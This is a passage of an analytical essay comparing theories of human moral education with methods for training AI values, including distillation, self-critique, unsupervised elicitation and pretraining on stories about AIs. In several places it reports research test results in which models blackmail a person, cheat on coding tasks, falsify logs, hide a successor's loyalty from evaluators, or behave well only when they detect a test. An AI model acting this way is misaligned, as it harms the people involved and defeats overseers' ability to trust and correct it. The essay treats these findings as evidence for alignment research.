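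Good behaviour can also generalise without documents that explain it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas it was trained in. So explanation is one way to get generalisation, and rewarding good behaviour in varied scenarios may be another. No experiment has yet compared the two with equal effort spent on each.

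Advice to give reasons is a good heuristic for training models. It led Anthropic to methods that worked, and following it takes little effort. It has come close to being tested as a prediction only in the comparison of reasons with subrules on policy misuse. That result needs repeating with sound reasons and with rewards that favour the opposite behaviour.

### Reasons that the learner works out

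A constructivist would also object that the models in all of these experiments were given reasons instead of working them out. Claude wrote the ethical reasoning, another copy of Claude corrected it, and the model in training learned to reproduce the result, like a pupil taking dictation. In Hoffman's theory, the parent also supplies the explanation, so the theory fits this sort of training fairly well. Kohlberg's method doesn't, because his pupils had to produce their own arguments and find out where those arguments failed.

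Two newer methods leave more of this work to the model. *Self-CTRL* (2026) has a model state a rule that describes its own behaviour, and rewards it when the two agree. Training can change either the rule or the behaviour. A vague rule, such as aiming to be good and respectful, does badly because judges can't agree on what it implies, so the model has an incentive to be specific. Training on eight categories of request also improved consistency in two others that were held back. The method resembles a teacher asking a pupil what principle she is following and then pointing out where she departs from it. But a model could also earn the reward by stating a bad rule precisely and following it.

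*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) uses a method closer to a dilemma discussion. The model answers a question, criticises its answer using a set of principles, and revises it. Each question comes with a new set, drawn from a large pool that people helped to write, so the model can't succeed by memorising one set of conclusions. Judges reward revisions that improve on the first answer. The aim is a model that can reason from whatever principles it is given, and this limits the method as a way of teaching values. Kohlberg expected pupils who argued well to arrive at better principles, whereas a model trained this way learns the skill of applying any constitution, so its good conduct still depends on someone giving it a good one.

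## Apprenticeship, coaching and discovery

Teachers have long disagreed about how much of the work to leave to the learner, who can copy a master, work everything out alone, or do something in between. Cognitive apprenticeship covers most of that range. Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman's original 1989 version had six methods, which Learning Theories' *Cognitive Apprenticeship (Collins et al.)* lists as modelling, coaching, scaffolding, articulation, reflection and exploration. The teacher is responsible for the first three and the pupil for the rest. A pupil writing up a failed science experiment might explain aloud why she kept a measurement that spoils her graph (articulation), then compare her report with an expert's account of a failure (reflection). ACU's *What is cognitive apprenticeship?* describes exploration as the stage when the support has faded and pupils choose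 problems as well as solve them.

In 1991 Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger argued that apprentices learn mainly by becoming members of a community. In one of their examples, apprentice tailors in Liberia started with buttons and hems, moved on to sewing, and cut cloth last. The early work was useful, and mistakes in it did little harm. Lave and Wenger also described apprentice butchers in a supermarket who wrapped meat where they couldn't see anyone cutting it, and so had little chance to learn to cut it themselves. On this view, a young scientist becomes honest about data partly because she wants to belong to a group that would stop trusting her if she weren't.

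Discovery learning requires much less of the teacher. Pupils get some materials or a problem and have to find the idea themselves. Jerome Bruner argued for it in 1961 but warned that pupils can't discover much in a subject they know nothing about.

### How much help pupils need

In 2006 the psychologists Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued that teaching with minimal guidance fails because working memory holds only a few items at once. Searching for a solution fills a novice's working memory, leaving little capacity for noticing why the solution works. Defenders of problem-based teaching replied that their lessons contain plenty of guidance, so the dispute was partly about what counts as discovery.

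Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues (2011), in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?*, analysed discovery lessons with and without help separately. In 108 studies, pupils who got neither guidance nor feedback learned 0.38 standard deviations less than explicitly taught pupils. The average taught pupil therefore did better than about 65% of those left to themselves. In 56 studies of discovery with help, pupils learned 0.30 standard deviations more than the comparison groups.

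The benefit of helping pupils depended on the kind of help. Guidance or regular feedback during the task gave an advantage of 0.50, and asking pupils to explain their thinking gave 0.36. Pupils who only had to come up with a rule or an answer did slightly worse than the comparison groups. Worked examples were the strongest alternative to discovery. Unassisted pupils trailed pupils who studied worked examples by 0.63, and even discovery with help had no clear advantage over worked examples.

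All of this concerns skills and knowledge, and none of the six subject categories covers moral conduct. Unassisted discovery had its largest disadvantage, 0.95, in verbal and social skills, a category that is less about values than its name suggests. It includes Bransford and Johnson's experiment with the paragraph about washing clothes. The nearest evidence on values comes from Kohlberg's dilemma discussions, and it is mostly about reasoning.

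A developer who applied this research would show a model worked examples, let it try for itself, and correct its attempts. Supervised fine-tuning includes only the worked examples.

### How errors compound

An expert rarely makes mistakes, so her demonstrations rarely show how to recover from one. Suppose an assistant learned to handle a company's email by copying flawless transcripts. In situations like those in the transcripts, it has a small probability ε at each step of departing from what the expert would do. If it tells a customer something false, no transcript shows what to do next, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong too.

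If the task has T steps, an error at the first step costs T mistakes, an error at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected total is roughly:

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

This grows with the square of T. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general limit as T²ε and explain that some tasks do show this growth. If the assistant could recover immediately after each mistake, the total would be only Tε. The table uses an ε of one in a thousand and takes into account that only the first error can push the assistant off course.

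| Steps in the task | Expected mistakes if it never recovers | Expected mistakes if it always recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |

Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, works much like coaching. The learner attempts the task, and the expert marks what she would have done in each situation it reached. The computer adds these corrections to the original demonstrations, retrains the learner on everything, and repeats. The learner then does worse than the expert by at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner gets into, and u is the most harm one mistake can do if the expert takes over straight afterwards. u is small when an expert could soon put things right. When a mistake is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

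One test of the method used a racing game whose track floats in space. A program that learned only from a human's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because they were all similar and none showed how to get back to the middle. After 15 rounds of corrections, the program stopped falling off. In a Super Mario game, a program that only copied the expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so the demonstrations included no jumps from right beside one.

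The same problem could arise in teaching honesty. If a teacher never says anything false, a pupil who only watches her doesn't see how to admit and correct a false statement. Transcripts for training a model could include an assistant correcting itself after misleading someone.

Later work narrows the case against copying. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that copying can also keep total error growing only in proportion to T. The result requires the −log *p* penalty that language models already use, a single model for every step, and an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. Under these conditions, even a method with live corrections can't do better without further assumptions. The result also assumes that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, which a small model that copies a large one may not be able to do.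 For experts whose behaviour varies, as a language model's does, error that grows with the square of T can still be unavoidable.

The advice to correct a learner's own attempts therefore holds up fairly well for machines. But it isn't a tested prediction of educational theory, because the statistical account also implies that a model will do badly in situations missing from its training data. If anything, the mathematics helps explain why human apprentices need coaching.

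### Coaching by another model

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, but usually gives only one score for each whole answer. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to playing chess without a coach, since a player who loses doesn't find out which move was the mistake. Copying a stronger model is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer and a teacher model grades every token of it, as a coach might grade every move.

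The grade compares the probabilities that the two models gave to the token. In the version Thinking Machines uses, the penalty is log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability). If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. If the teacher gave it 0.6, the student gets a bonus of about 0.18.

On-policy distillation can save a lot of computing. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen team in which reinforcement learning raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 55.0% to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

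A coach also has to be good at dealing with the learner's mistakes, though, which is a different ability from doing the task well. In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions about images, either by copying a larger model's correct solutions or by having the larger model coach it. On questions about charts, where the larger model finished 99% of its solutions, coaching on 300 questions came within 1.4 points of copying on 3,000. On geometry problems, the larger model ran out of space before finishing 22% of its solutions. With 900 training problems, the coached model finished 63% of its test answers, compared with 76% for the model that copied, and was 7.9 points less accurate.

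Coaching even undid some earlier learning. When Yang and colleagues gave geometry coaching to students that had already learned by copying, the share of finished answers fell from 76% to 62%. Copying had used only the teacher's correct solutions, whereas coaching passed on whatever the teacher would do next. When the researchers asked the teacher to continue a student's unfinished answer, the teacher rarely finished it, even with the correct answer in its prompt. They don't regard this as proof that the teacher caused the drop.

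Similar problems could affect the teaching of values. Thinking Machines gives an example in which a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher penalises the phrases that led to the mistake but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it. If a student reasoned its way to blackmailing Kyle, a teacher that would never blackmail anyone might likewise penalise the early reasoning heavily and the threat itself hardly at all. Before using a well-behaved model as a coach, a developer should test how it continues a transcript that has already gone wrong.

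The benefit of practising on one's own attempts is also less certain than early results suggested. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied only whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. The best average scores were 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. The formula for comparing the two models mattered more. Scores across versions ranged from 71% to 73% when the formula mainly penalised the student for leaving out what the teacher would say, and from 35% to 72% when it mainly penalised the student for saying what the teacher wouldn't. How much the student forgot depended mainly on the size of each training step.

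Piskorz and colleagues did find one consistent advantage of the student's own text, on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but it didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* reports that the teacher's grades are very noisy, and that most of the improvement comes from making the student's least likely words even less likely. A method that did this without a teacher also improved reasoning substantially.

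Some evidence from values training suggests that a model's own text helps. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) revisits the training that Li and colleagues used against misconduct. The good behaviour survived better when the researchers mixed in harmless answers from the model, or used midtraining, than when they fine-tuned on the alignment examples alone. But these answers are not corrections, so the result doesn't show that coaching works for values.

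### Working out the goal behind the behaviour

An apprentice also has to work out what the master is trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning gives a machine a similar task, which is to observe behaviour and look for a reward that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds behaviour that earns a given reward. Researchers commonly assume that people choose an action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), so they usually prefer better actions but sometimes choose worse ones.

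Behaviour alone is never enough to determine what someone values. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. More realistic explanations can also be hard to tell apart. For example, a clerk who reports her errors while her manager watches may value honesty or fear being caught.

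A helpful teacher can choose behaviour that settles such questions. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell described cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person and a robot both want what the person values, but only the person knows what that is. They proved that the person may do better by acting differently from how she would alone.

An adapted version of their example shows why. The person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Working alone, she would make two staples. If she did the same here, the robot would conclude that she prefers staples by some unknown margin and make 90 of them.

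| What she makes | Value of her two items | What the robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gains more than four by giving up 0.02. In experiments published in 2016, Mark Ho and colleagues found that people adjust their behaviour in this way. Participants showing someone a task behaved differently from those simply doing it, broadly as a mathematical model of teaching predicted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning programs also learned more from the participants showing the task than from those doing it.

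Records of an assistant's ordinary good work are like the expert working alone. In most of them, the honest answer also pleases the user, so they can't show whether the assistant cares about honesty or about pleasing the user. A better lesson would include cases where the honest answer and the pleasing one differ. Baines and colleagues' trading experiment is consistent with this, since a small share of assignments that distinguished between two policies had more influence than thousands that fitted both. However, the statistical account also predicts that unambiguous examples teach more.

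The cooperative theory's more distinctive claim is that a learner should draw different conclusions from the same example depending on whether someone chose it as a lesson. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on identical transcripts, with a note telling one copy that a teacher selected them to illustrate a principle and the other that they came from a random log. If the first copy applied the principle more broadly in later tests without the notes, the result would support the theory's prediction.

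### Examples or rewards

Developers often have to choose between showing a model good answers and rewarding it for finding them. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared these methods on a card game in which a model has to combine four numbers to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, the instructions changed their values to 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while fine-tuning on examples lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Its accuracy at each step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with rewards and fell to 1.3% with examples.

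The comparison gave the methods different amounts of help, so these figures are weaker evidence for discovery than they seem. All the reinforcement learning started from a model already trained on examples, and it didn't work well without that training. The model also got feedback after each attempt, which in Alfieri and colleagues' terms is closer to guided discovery than to leaving the learner alone.

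Later studies found that the gap depends heavily on the examples. In a typical comparison, a model trained with rewards tries each question several times, while a model trained on examples sees one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained models on mathematics and tested them on reasoning in other subjects. Reinforcement learning raised the average score in those subjects from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per question did worse, but fine-tuning on as many solutions as the reinforcement learning model had attempted, about 138,000 in total, did about as well. Most of those solutions had wrong final answers, but they may still have contained useful steps.

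The learner also improved more from example solutions written by a model close to it than from those written by a stronger model, and a mixture worked best. With the larger dataset, training on 90% of examples from the closer model and 10% from the stronger one beat reinforcement learning. But the closer model was a copy of the learner that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the method still relied on rewards to help produce most of its examples.

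Other papers agree that the original contrast was too simple. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning with suitable data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons differed in training length and in whether the examples included long reasoning.

In classrooms, too, worked examples do about as well as discovery with help, but the explanations differ. Sweller and his colleagues argue that worked examples help students by saving working memory. Hou and colleagues found that larger datasets contain more of the rare methods for solving a problem, and that models then use those methods in other subjects. This statistical account explains the result in models well enough, so the agreement with classroom research is probably a coincidence.

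None of these experiments measured values. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but an honest reply may come from a model that values honesty or from one that has only learned what testers want to see. Evidence from safety training is more relevant. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that a set of safety examples from DeepSeek-R1 helped a model derived from DeepSeek more than it helped one from IBM's Granite family. This fits Hou and colleagues' finding that learners do better with examples from a similar model. Fine-tuning for safety also often weakened reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues saw similar effects on the honeypot tests whether they used the same scenarios for examples or for rewards, so the content of the training may matter more for values than the choice between these methods.

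### Can a model find good values by itself?

The cycle of self-criticism and revision in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* resembles Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022). In Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to revise its answers to harmful requests, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers using similar principles, and its choices provide the rewards for reinforcement learning. This method is closer to articulation and reflection than to discovery because people still write the principles. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that models trained with Constitutional AI or ordinary RLHF can still fail to apply their values in new contexts.

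Unsupervised elicitation removes the written principles too. It assumes that pretraining has already taught the model the relevant ideas and that developers only need to bring them out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applies a method called internal coherence maximization to claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". The method starts by labelling a few claims true or false at random. It then proposes new labels and changes to old ones, and mostly keeps those that raise a score. The score is higher when the model can predict each label from all the others, and lower when labels contradict each other.

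Suppose there are 1,000 claims. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 based on the others, the logarithms of these probabilities add up to about −105. With random labels, each probability would be about 0.5 and the total about −693, so the search moves towards labels that follow a pattern.

For all four pretrained models, the resulting labels agreed with people's judgements at least 81% of the time on a sample of 2,024 everyday moral claims. Chat versions of the same models agreed less often, even with examples in their prompts. Fine-tuning models on their own labels worked about as well as fine-tuning them on human labels. Results varied by type of question. In the smallest Llama model, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on common-sense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which of two events was more pleasant.

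Research on classroom discovery would suggest the opposite, that a learner without guidance or feedback should do worse than one with human labels. Bruner's warning explains why this comparison is misleading here, since a pretrained model has already read an enormous amount about everyday morality and is not a novice. The two benchmarks had also been public for years, so some of their content may have been in the training text.

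Coherence can't establish that the elicited values are good. A set of labels could mark every kind act wrong and every cruel act right without contradiction. The method avoids such labels only if the usual judgements are easier for the model to predict, so it is a way of recovering common opinion. Even the improvement that Alizadeh and colleagues report on social bias is hard to interpret. They counted a model's failure to affirm that a group has a human right as an error, and the error rate fell from 12.0% in pretrained models to 4.1%. But some groups are in fact denied such rights, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been accurate. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", all the models made far fewer errors.

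Alizadeh and colleagues also used their labels to train a model of moral preferences, then rewarded a chat assistant for answers that scored well under it. The assistant won 71.7% of comparisons with an assistant whose rewards came from human labels. But winning comparisons between answers is weak evidence of how an assistant will act when tempted, since models blackmailed Kyle even after noting that this could count as blackmail.

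### A master who knows more, and a community to join

Apprenticeship assumes that the master is better at the work, which becomes harder to arrange as models improve. Alizadeh and colleagues mention that models already far outperform people at guessing an author's gender from a writing sample. A weaker teacher may still help. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that compares a weaker teacher before and after reinforcement learning. The difference shows which choices the training made more likely, and a stronger student can learn from that change without falling to the teacher's level. Human coaches do something similar when they train athletes who could easily beat them.

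With values, it is less clear what it means for the master to know more. A model may know more moral philosophy than its developers and still be more willing to blackmail someone. Its teacher needs to behave better than it does, or at least recognise better behaviour, and many developers now rely on other models for this. The teacher model then teaches its own flaws as well. Its influence may be hard to see, because a model can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to them.

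The comparison with Lave and Wenger's communities is looser still. An apprentice tailor works among people who remember his mistakes, and he expects to become one of them. A model in training receives corrections and scores, but it has no colleagues whose respect it could lose. After release, a user's disapproval can change the rest of a conversation but ordinarily doesn't change the model's weights. Calling a model a junior colleague may still help developers decide how much authority to give it, just as the tailors kept beginners away from expensive cloth until they had practised on hems.

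## Role models in stories and documents

Children learn from people they will never meet, including characters in stories. Social learning theory, which the psychologist Albert Bandura developed from the 1960s onwards, holds that people learn behaviour by observing others, whether real or fictional. It also holds that a child who sees an act turn out well for someone else is more likely to copy it.

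Bandura distinguished between learning an act and performing it. In an experiment he published in 1965, young children watched a film of an adult hitting and shouting at an inflatable doll. Some children saw the adult get sweets and praise at the end, others saw the adult get a scolding, and the rest saw neither. Children who had seen the scolding copied the attack less when left alone with a doll. But when an experimenter offered treats for showing what the adult had done, these children reproduced it about as well as the others.

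The theory implies that a language model trained on text about well-behaved AIs will behave better itself. The statistical account implies much the same, since a model trained on text about truthful AIs is more likely to predict that the next AI in a text will tell the truth. The two differ more on whether showing the consequences of behavior matters. A story in which a lie is punished still contains a lie, so the statistical account gives no obvious reason to expect a model trained on it to lie less.

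### George Washington and Pinocchio

Until fairly recently, nobody had checked whether the classic stories about honesty make children more honest. *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) tested three of them on 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. The children played a game of guessing toys from their sounds, which included the same peeking test as the studies of punishment. Most children peeked while the experimenter was away. When she came back, she read the child a story and then asked whether the child had peeked.

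The researchers expected all three stories to make children more likely to confess, but only one did. About half of the children who had peeked confessed after hearing how George Washington admitted cutting down a cherry tree and his father praised his honesty, compared with about 30% of those who heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with honesty. "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" made no significant difference. The researchers then read 60 more children a version in which George denies the deed, and his father finds out and takes away his axe, but this didn't work either.

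Lee and colleagues conclude that stressing the benefits of honesty works better than stressing the negative consequences of lying. But the new ending changed George's conduct as well as its consequences, so it removed both the example of honesty and the reward. A version in which George confesses and his father is furious would have separated their effects. A later study by Talwar's team, described in McGill University's *Victoria Talwar, ECP, Publishes Paper in Developmental Psychology on Children's Honesty Promotion*, gives some evidence on this. Seven- and eight-year-olds lied less after either an example of honesty or information about its benefits, while the only reduction the summary reports for preschoolers came from combining the two.

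Attempts to repeat the original finding have had mixed results. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest success, using Chinese stories with 108 five- and six-year-olds who had all peeked. After a story about a boy whose uncle praises him for admitting that he picked some flowers, 36% confessed, compared with 14% after a story about a punished lie and 8% after an unrelated story. In a second study, the experimenter told children that she would be happy if they told the truth. Only 14% confessed when they heard this without a story, compared with 37% when the story was added, so the story did more than remind children that adults like honesty.

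Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, also found a benefit from the George Washington story in Chinese children aged seven to ten, but not in eleven-year-olds. Overall, 79% of the children who heard it behaved honestly, compared with 43% of the comparison group. These figures count children who never peeked as honest. The children heard the story after they had the opportunity to peek, so it could not have affected whether they did, and part of the gap may be due to chance.

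Other results are less favourable. Sai and colleagues report that a Romanian study found no effect from either kind of story, and that a Singaporean one found an effect at ages three and four but not at five and six. The Singaporean stories had animal characters, which NUS's *Can classic moral stories with anthropomorphized animal characters promote children’s honesty?* (2025) describes as less effective than human ones at encouraging kindness. In Turkey, Aydin's *Do Stories About Lying and Honesty Reduce Lie-Telling Behaviors in Children?* (2024) found nearly the opposite of the Canadian result. Among 176 four- and five-year-olds, only "Pinocchio" significantly reduced lying. Aydin told the stories before the guessing game and classified every child as truthful or lying, so "Pinocchio" may have worked by discouraging peeking.

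The instructions after the story may explain some of the disagreement. The Canadian experimenters told children to be like George Washington, or not to be like Pinocchio, just before asking about the toy. Ding, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied 383 children in *An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty* and found that stories about rewarded honesty worked only when someone encouraged the children to be like the main character. But the Chinese preschoolers confessed more without this encouragement, so it can't always be necessary. A story about rewarded honesty probably makes some young children more truthful for a few minutes, but none of these experiments showed that the effect lasts.

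### Books about good and bad AIs

Language models are trained on a lot of text about AIs, much of it about AIs that deceive or overpower people. Some researchers worry that this could be self-fulfilling, because a model that has to write as an AI may draw on those descriptions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the text about AI in their training data.

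The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a good action and a tempting bad one. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated thousands of synthetic documents, including news articles, lectures and science fiction, in which an AI faces a similar situation and explains its choice. The AI chose well in one set of documents and badly in the other. The researchers trained a separate model on each set, which made up about 1% of that model's training text. They trained a third model on the ordinary text, and a fourth on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. They generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which were based on a textbook.

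| What the model read | Bad choices on questions with matching documents | Bad choices on textbook questions | Bad choices on matching questions after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Guessing would produce bad choices half the time, so the 45% rate for ordinary text is closer to guessing than to a preference for bad actions. If a model reliably chooses the good action on some questions and guesses on the rest, a 45% rate means that it chooses reliably on only 10% of all the questions. On the same assumption, the documents about well-behaved AIs raised this share to 82%. The documents about misbehaving AIs raised the rate of bad choices to only 51% when the researchers spread them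 throughout the training text, but to 67% or more when they added them only near the end.

The improvement on the textbook questions shows that the model hadn't just memorised what to do in each scenario. But those questions had the same form and covered related dangers, so they are a fairly easy test of generalisation. The documents had much less effect on broad personality traits such as openness and conscientiousness, where the models' questionnaire answers barely differed.

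The last column of the table shows the results after all four models had the same training as assistants, when their instructions described them as helpful, honest and harmless. That training included 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model that had read about well-behaved AIs was still well ahead. Surprisingly, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But when the bad examples came only near the end of pretraining or afterwards, they left the finished model worse than the ordinary one.

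A simple theory of role models would not predict that a model trained on bad examples could turn out better than one trained on ordinary text. This result is consistent with Bandura's distinction between learning a behavior and performing it, but his theory did not predict that knowing how to misbehave would help. The researchers trained each model only once, so a repeat might give a different result.

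Good examples in pretraining also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports rates of emergent misalignment between 6.6% and 7.3% in two models pretrained on such examples and one that was not. Inoculation prompting cut the rate to 0.3% or less in all three.

### The constitution as reading matter

Anthropic's documents had a more specific role model, because many were about Claude itself. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other texts that might exist in a world where people discuss its constitution. Some criticized the constitution, since real readers would disagree about it. The researchers trained a model on these documents and fictional stories about admirable AIs, and then on a small set of ordinary chats. In the blackmail test, misconduct fell from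 65% to 19%. Adding more documents kept helping, up to at least 350 million tokens.

Models also learned the constitution better from documents than from conversations with the same content. The researchers made each conversation by adding a user's question to a document and having the assistant answer with a lightly reworded version of it. Models trained on the original documents remembered the constitution more accurately and made up less about it, though the advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers think documents worked better because a model gets most of its knowledge from documents in pretraining, and learns from chats mainly how the assistant behaves. A model that sees the assistant state unfamiliar facts in a chat might learn that the assistant makes things up.

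On their own, just 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that followed the constitution significantly reduced misconduct on the honeypot tests, although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations. Anthropic later wrote about 12,000 stories in which a character shows good mental health, for example by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. The narrator describes the character's thoughts and feelings, which a transcript of good behaviour usually leaves out. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure that the focus on mental health matters, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work just as well.

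Fiction did much worse in the other study. Tice and colleagues rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The novels came to about 880 million tokens, compared with 500 million for the targeted documents used at the same stage, but the targeted documents worked far better. The AI was often a minor character in these novels, and much of the text was about scenery and plot, whereas Anthropic's stories centred on the AI's decisions. The two studies also used different tests and models, so comparing them can't show which kind of fiction is better, but a character who rarely appears is probably a weak example for a model.

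Neither of Anthropic's story experiments compared its stories with equally long ones about other subjects or about badly behaved AIs, so it is unclear whether the model needed good examples or just more text about AIs facing decisions. OpenAI's comparison of good and bad examples, mentioned earlier, is relevant here, and its results are much less encouraging.

### OpenAI's contrary result

Using some of the documents that Tice and colleagues had released, OpenAI ran an experiment on a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. After pretraining, OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, but left out safety training so that the effect of the documents would be easier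 to see.

On the original two-option questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the first study and all three chose well much more often. The gaps shrank further on the textbook questions. The two sets of documents gave similar results on five of seven tests that used chat or written scenarios. On the other two, the copy that had read about misbehaving AIs did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare, and the copy that had read about well-behaved AIs did better on a blackmail test.

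In the third group of tests, the model had to carry out tasks, including programming problems that it could solve only by cheating. The copy that had read about well-behaved AIs was the most honest on a test about falsifying logs and the worst on one about checking long documents. The three copies' average results on these tests didn't differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that bad examples sometimes helped because they made misconduct more prominent, which lets a model learn good behaviour faster from later rewards. The surprising result in the small models has a similar explanation. OpenAI also notes that documents about AIs under test may make a model better at recognising tests, in which case its behaviour would improve only when it detected signs of a test.

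### Where the studies differ

| | Tice and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | AIs in scenarios from the test | Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs | A selection of Tice and colleagues' documents |
| Amount | 5.5 billion tokens | Up to about 350 million | About 340 million |
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Small and medium-sized Claude models | Similar to o4-mini |
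| Later training | Assistant training with some safety examples | General chats, followed in some runs by rewards for harmlessness | Reasoning and coding, without safety training |
| Tests | Choices between two actions | Honeypots and broader audits | Choices, chat and agent tasks |

The conflict is smaller than the headline results suggest. OpenAI reproduced the effect on the two-option questions. The effect disappeared on harder tests, but the small models weren't capable enough to take those. OpenAI also found that good examples helped on blackmail, the test most similar to Anthropic's. The results differ mainly on how far the benefit spreads. Anthropic's models also improved on its broader automated alignment assessment, whereas OpenAI saw no consistent benefit outside the questions that resembled the documents.

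This may be due to the content of the documents. Anthropic's described the character that the model would later play, by name and in detail, while OpenAI's described invented AIs with names such as Astra and Quill. A model may treat text about Claude as a description of its own role and text about Astra as just another story. The amount of text is unlikely to be the reason, since both companies used similar amounts.

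Later training is the other strong candidate explanation. After training some models on the documents, Anthropic rewarded them for harmlessness, and the benefit of the documents lasted through this stage. OpenAI rewarded only reasoning and coding. Good examples might have little effect without later practice in good conduct, just as a story about George Washington may have little effect unless an adult asks the child to be like him. But Anthropic's documents reduced blackmail even before those rewards, so such practice can't be essential.

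One experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would first train eight copies of the same pretrained model on four sets of documents, two per set. The first set would describe the assistant by name and explain its constitution, the second would show unnamed AIs behaving well, the third would show unnamed AIs behaving badly, and the fourth would discuss AI without describing its conduct, as articles about computer chips do. One copy from each pair would then train only on reasoning, and the other on reasoning and harmlessness. All eight would take the two-option questions, the blackmail test and OpenAI's agent tasks.

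If content explains the disagreement, the copies trained on text about the named assistant should do best after either kind of later training. If later training explains it, both sets of good examples should help much more in the copies also trained on harmlessness. If only making the subject prominent matters, the bad examples should work about as well as the good ones, and both should work better than the articles about chips. Researchers would need several runs of each version, because the differences on OpenAI's agent tasks were small and inconsistent.

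None of the three studies tested what is distinctive about social learning theory, because none compared the same conduct with different consequences. Researchers could train one model on documents in which an AI admits a mistake and its users thank it, and another on documents in which the users replace it after the same admission. Bandura's theory predicts that the first model would admit mistakes more often. The statistical account predicts little difference, unless the writing around the two endings also differs. For now, providing good role models is a useful heuristic, but the statistical account would also predict its clearest successes.

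### Values and expectations

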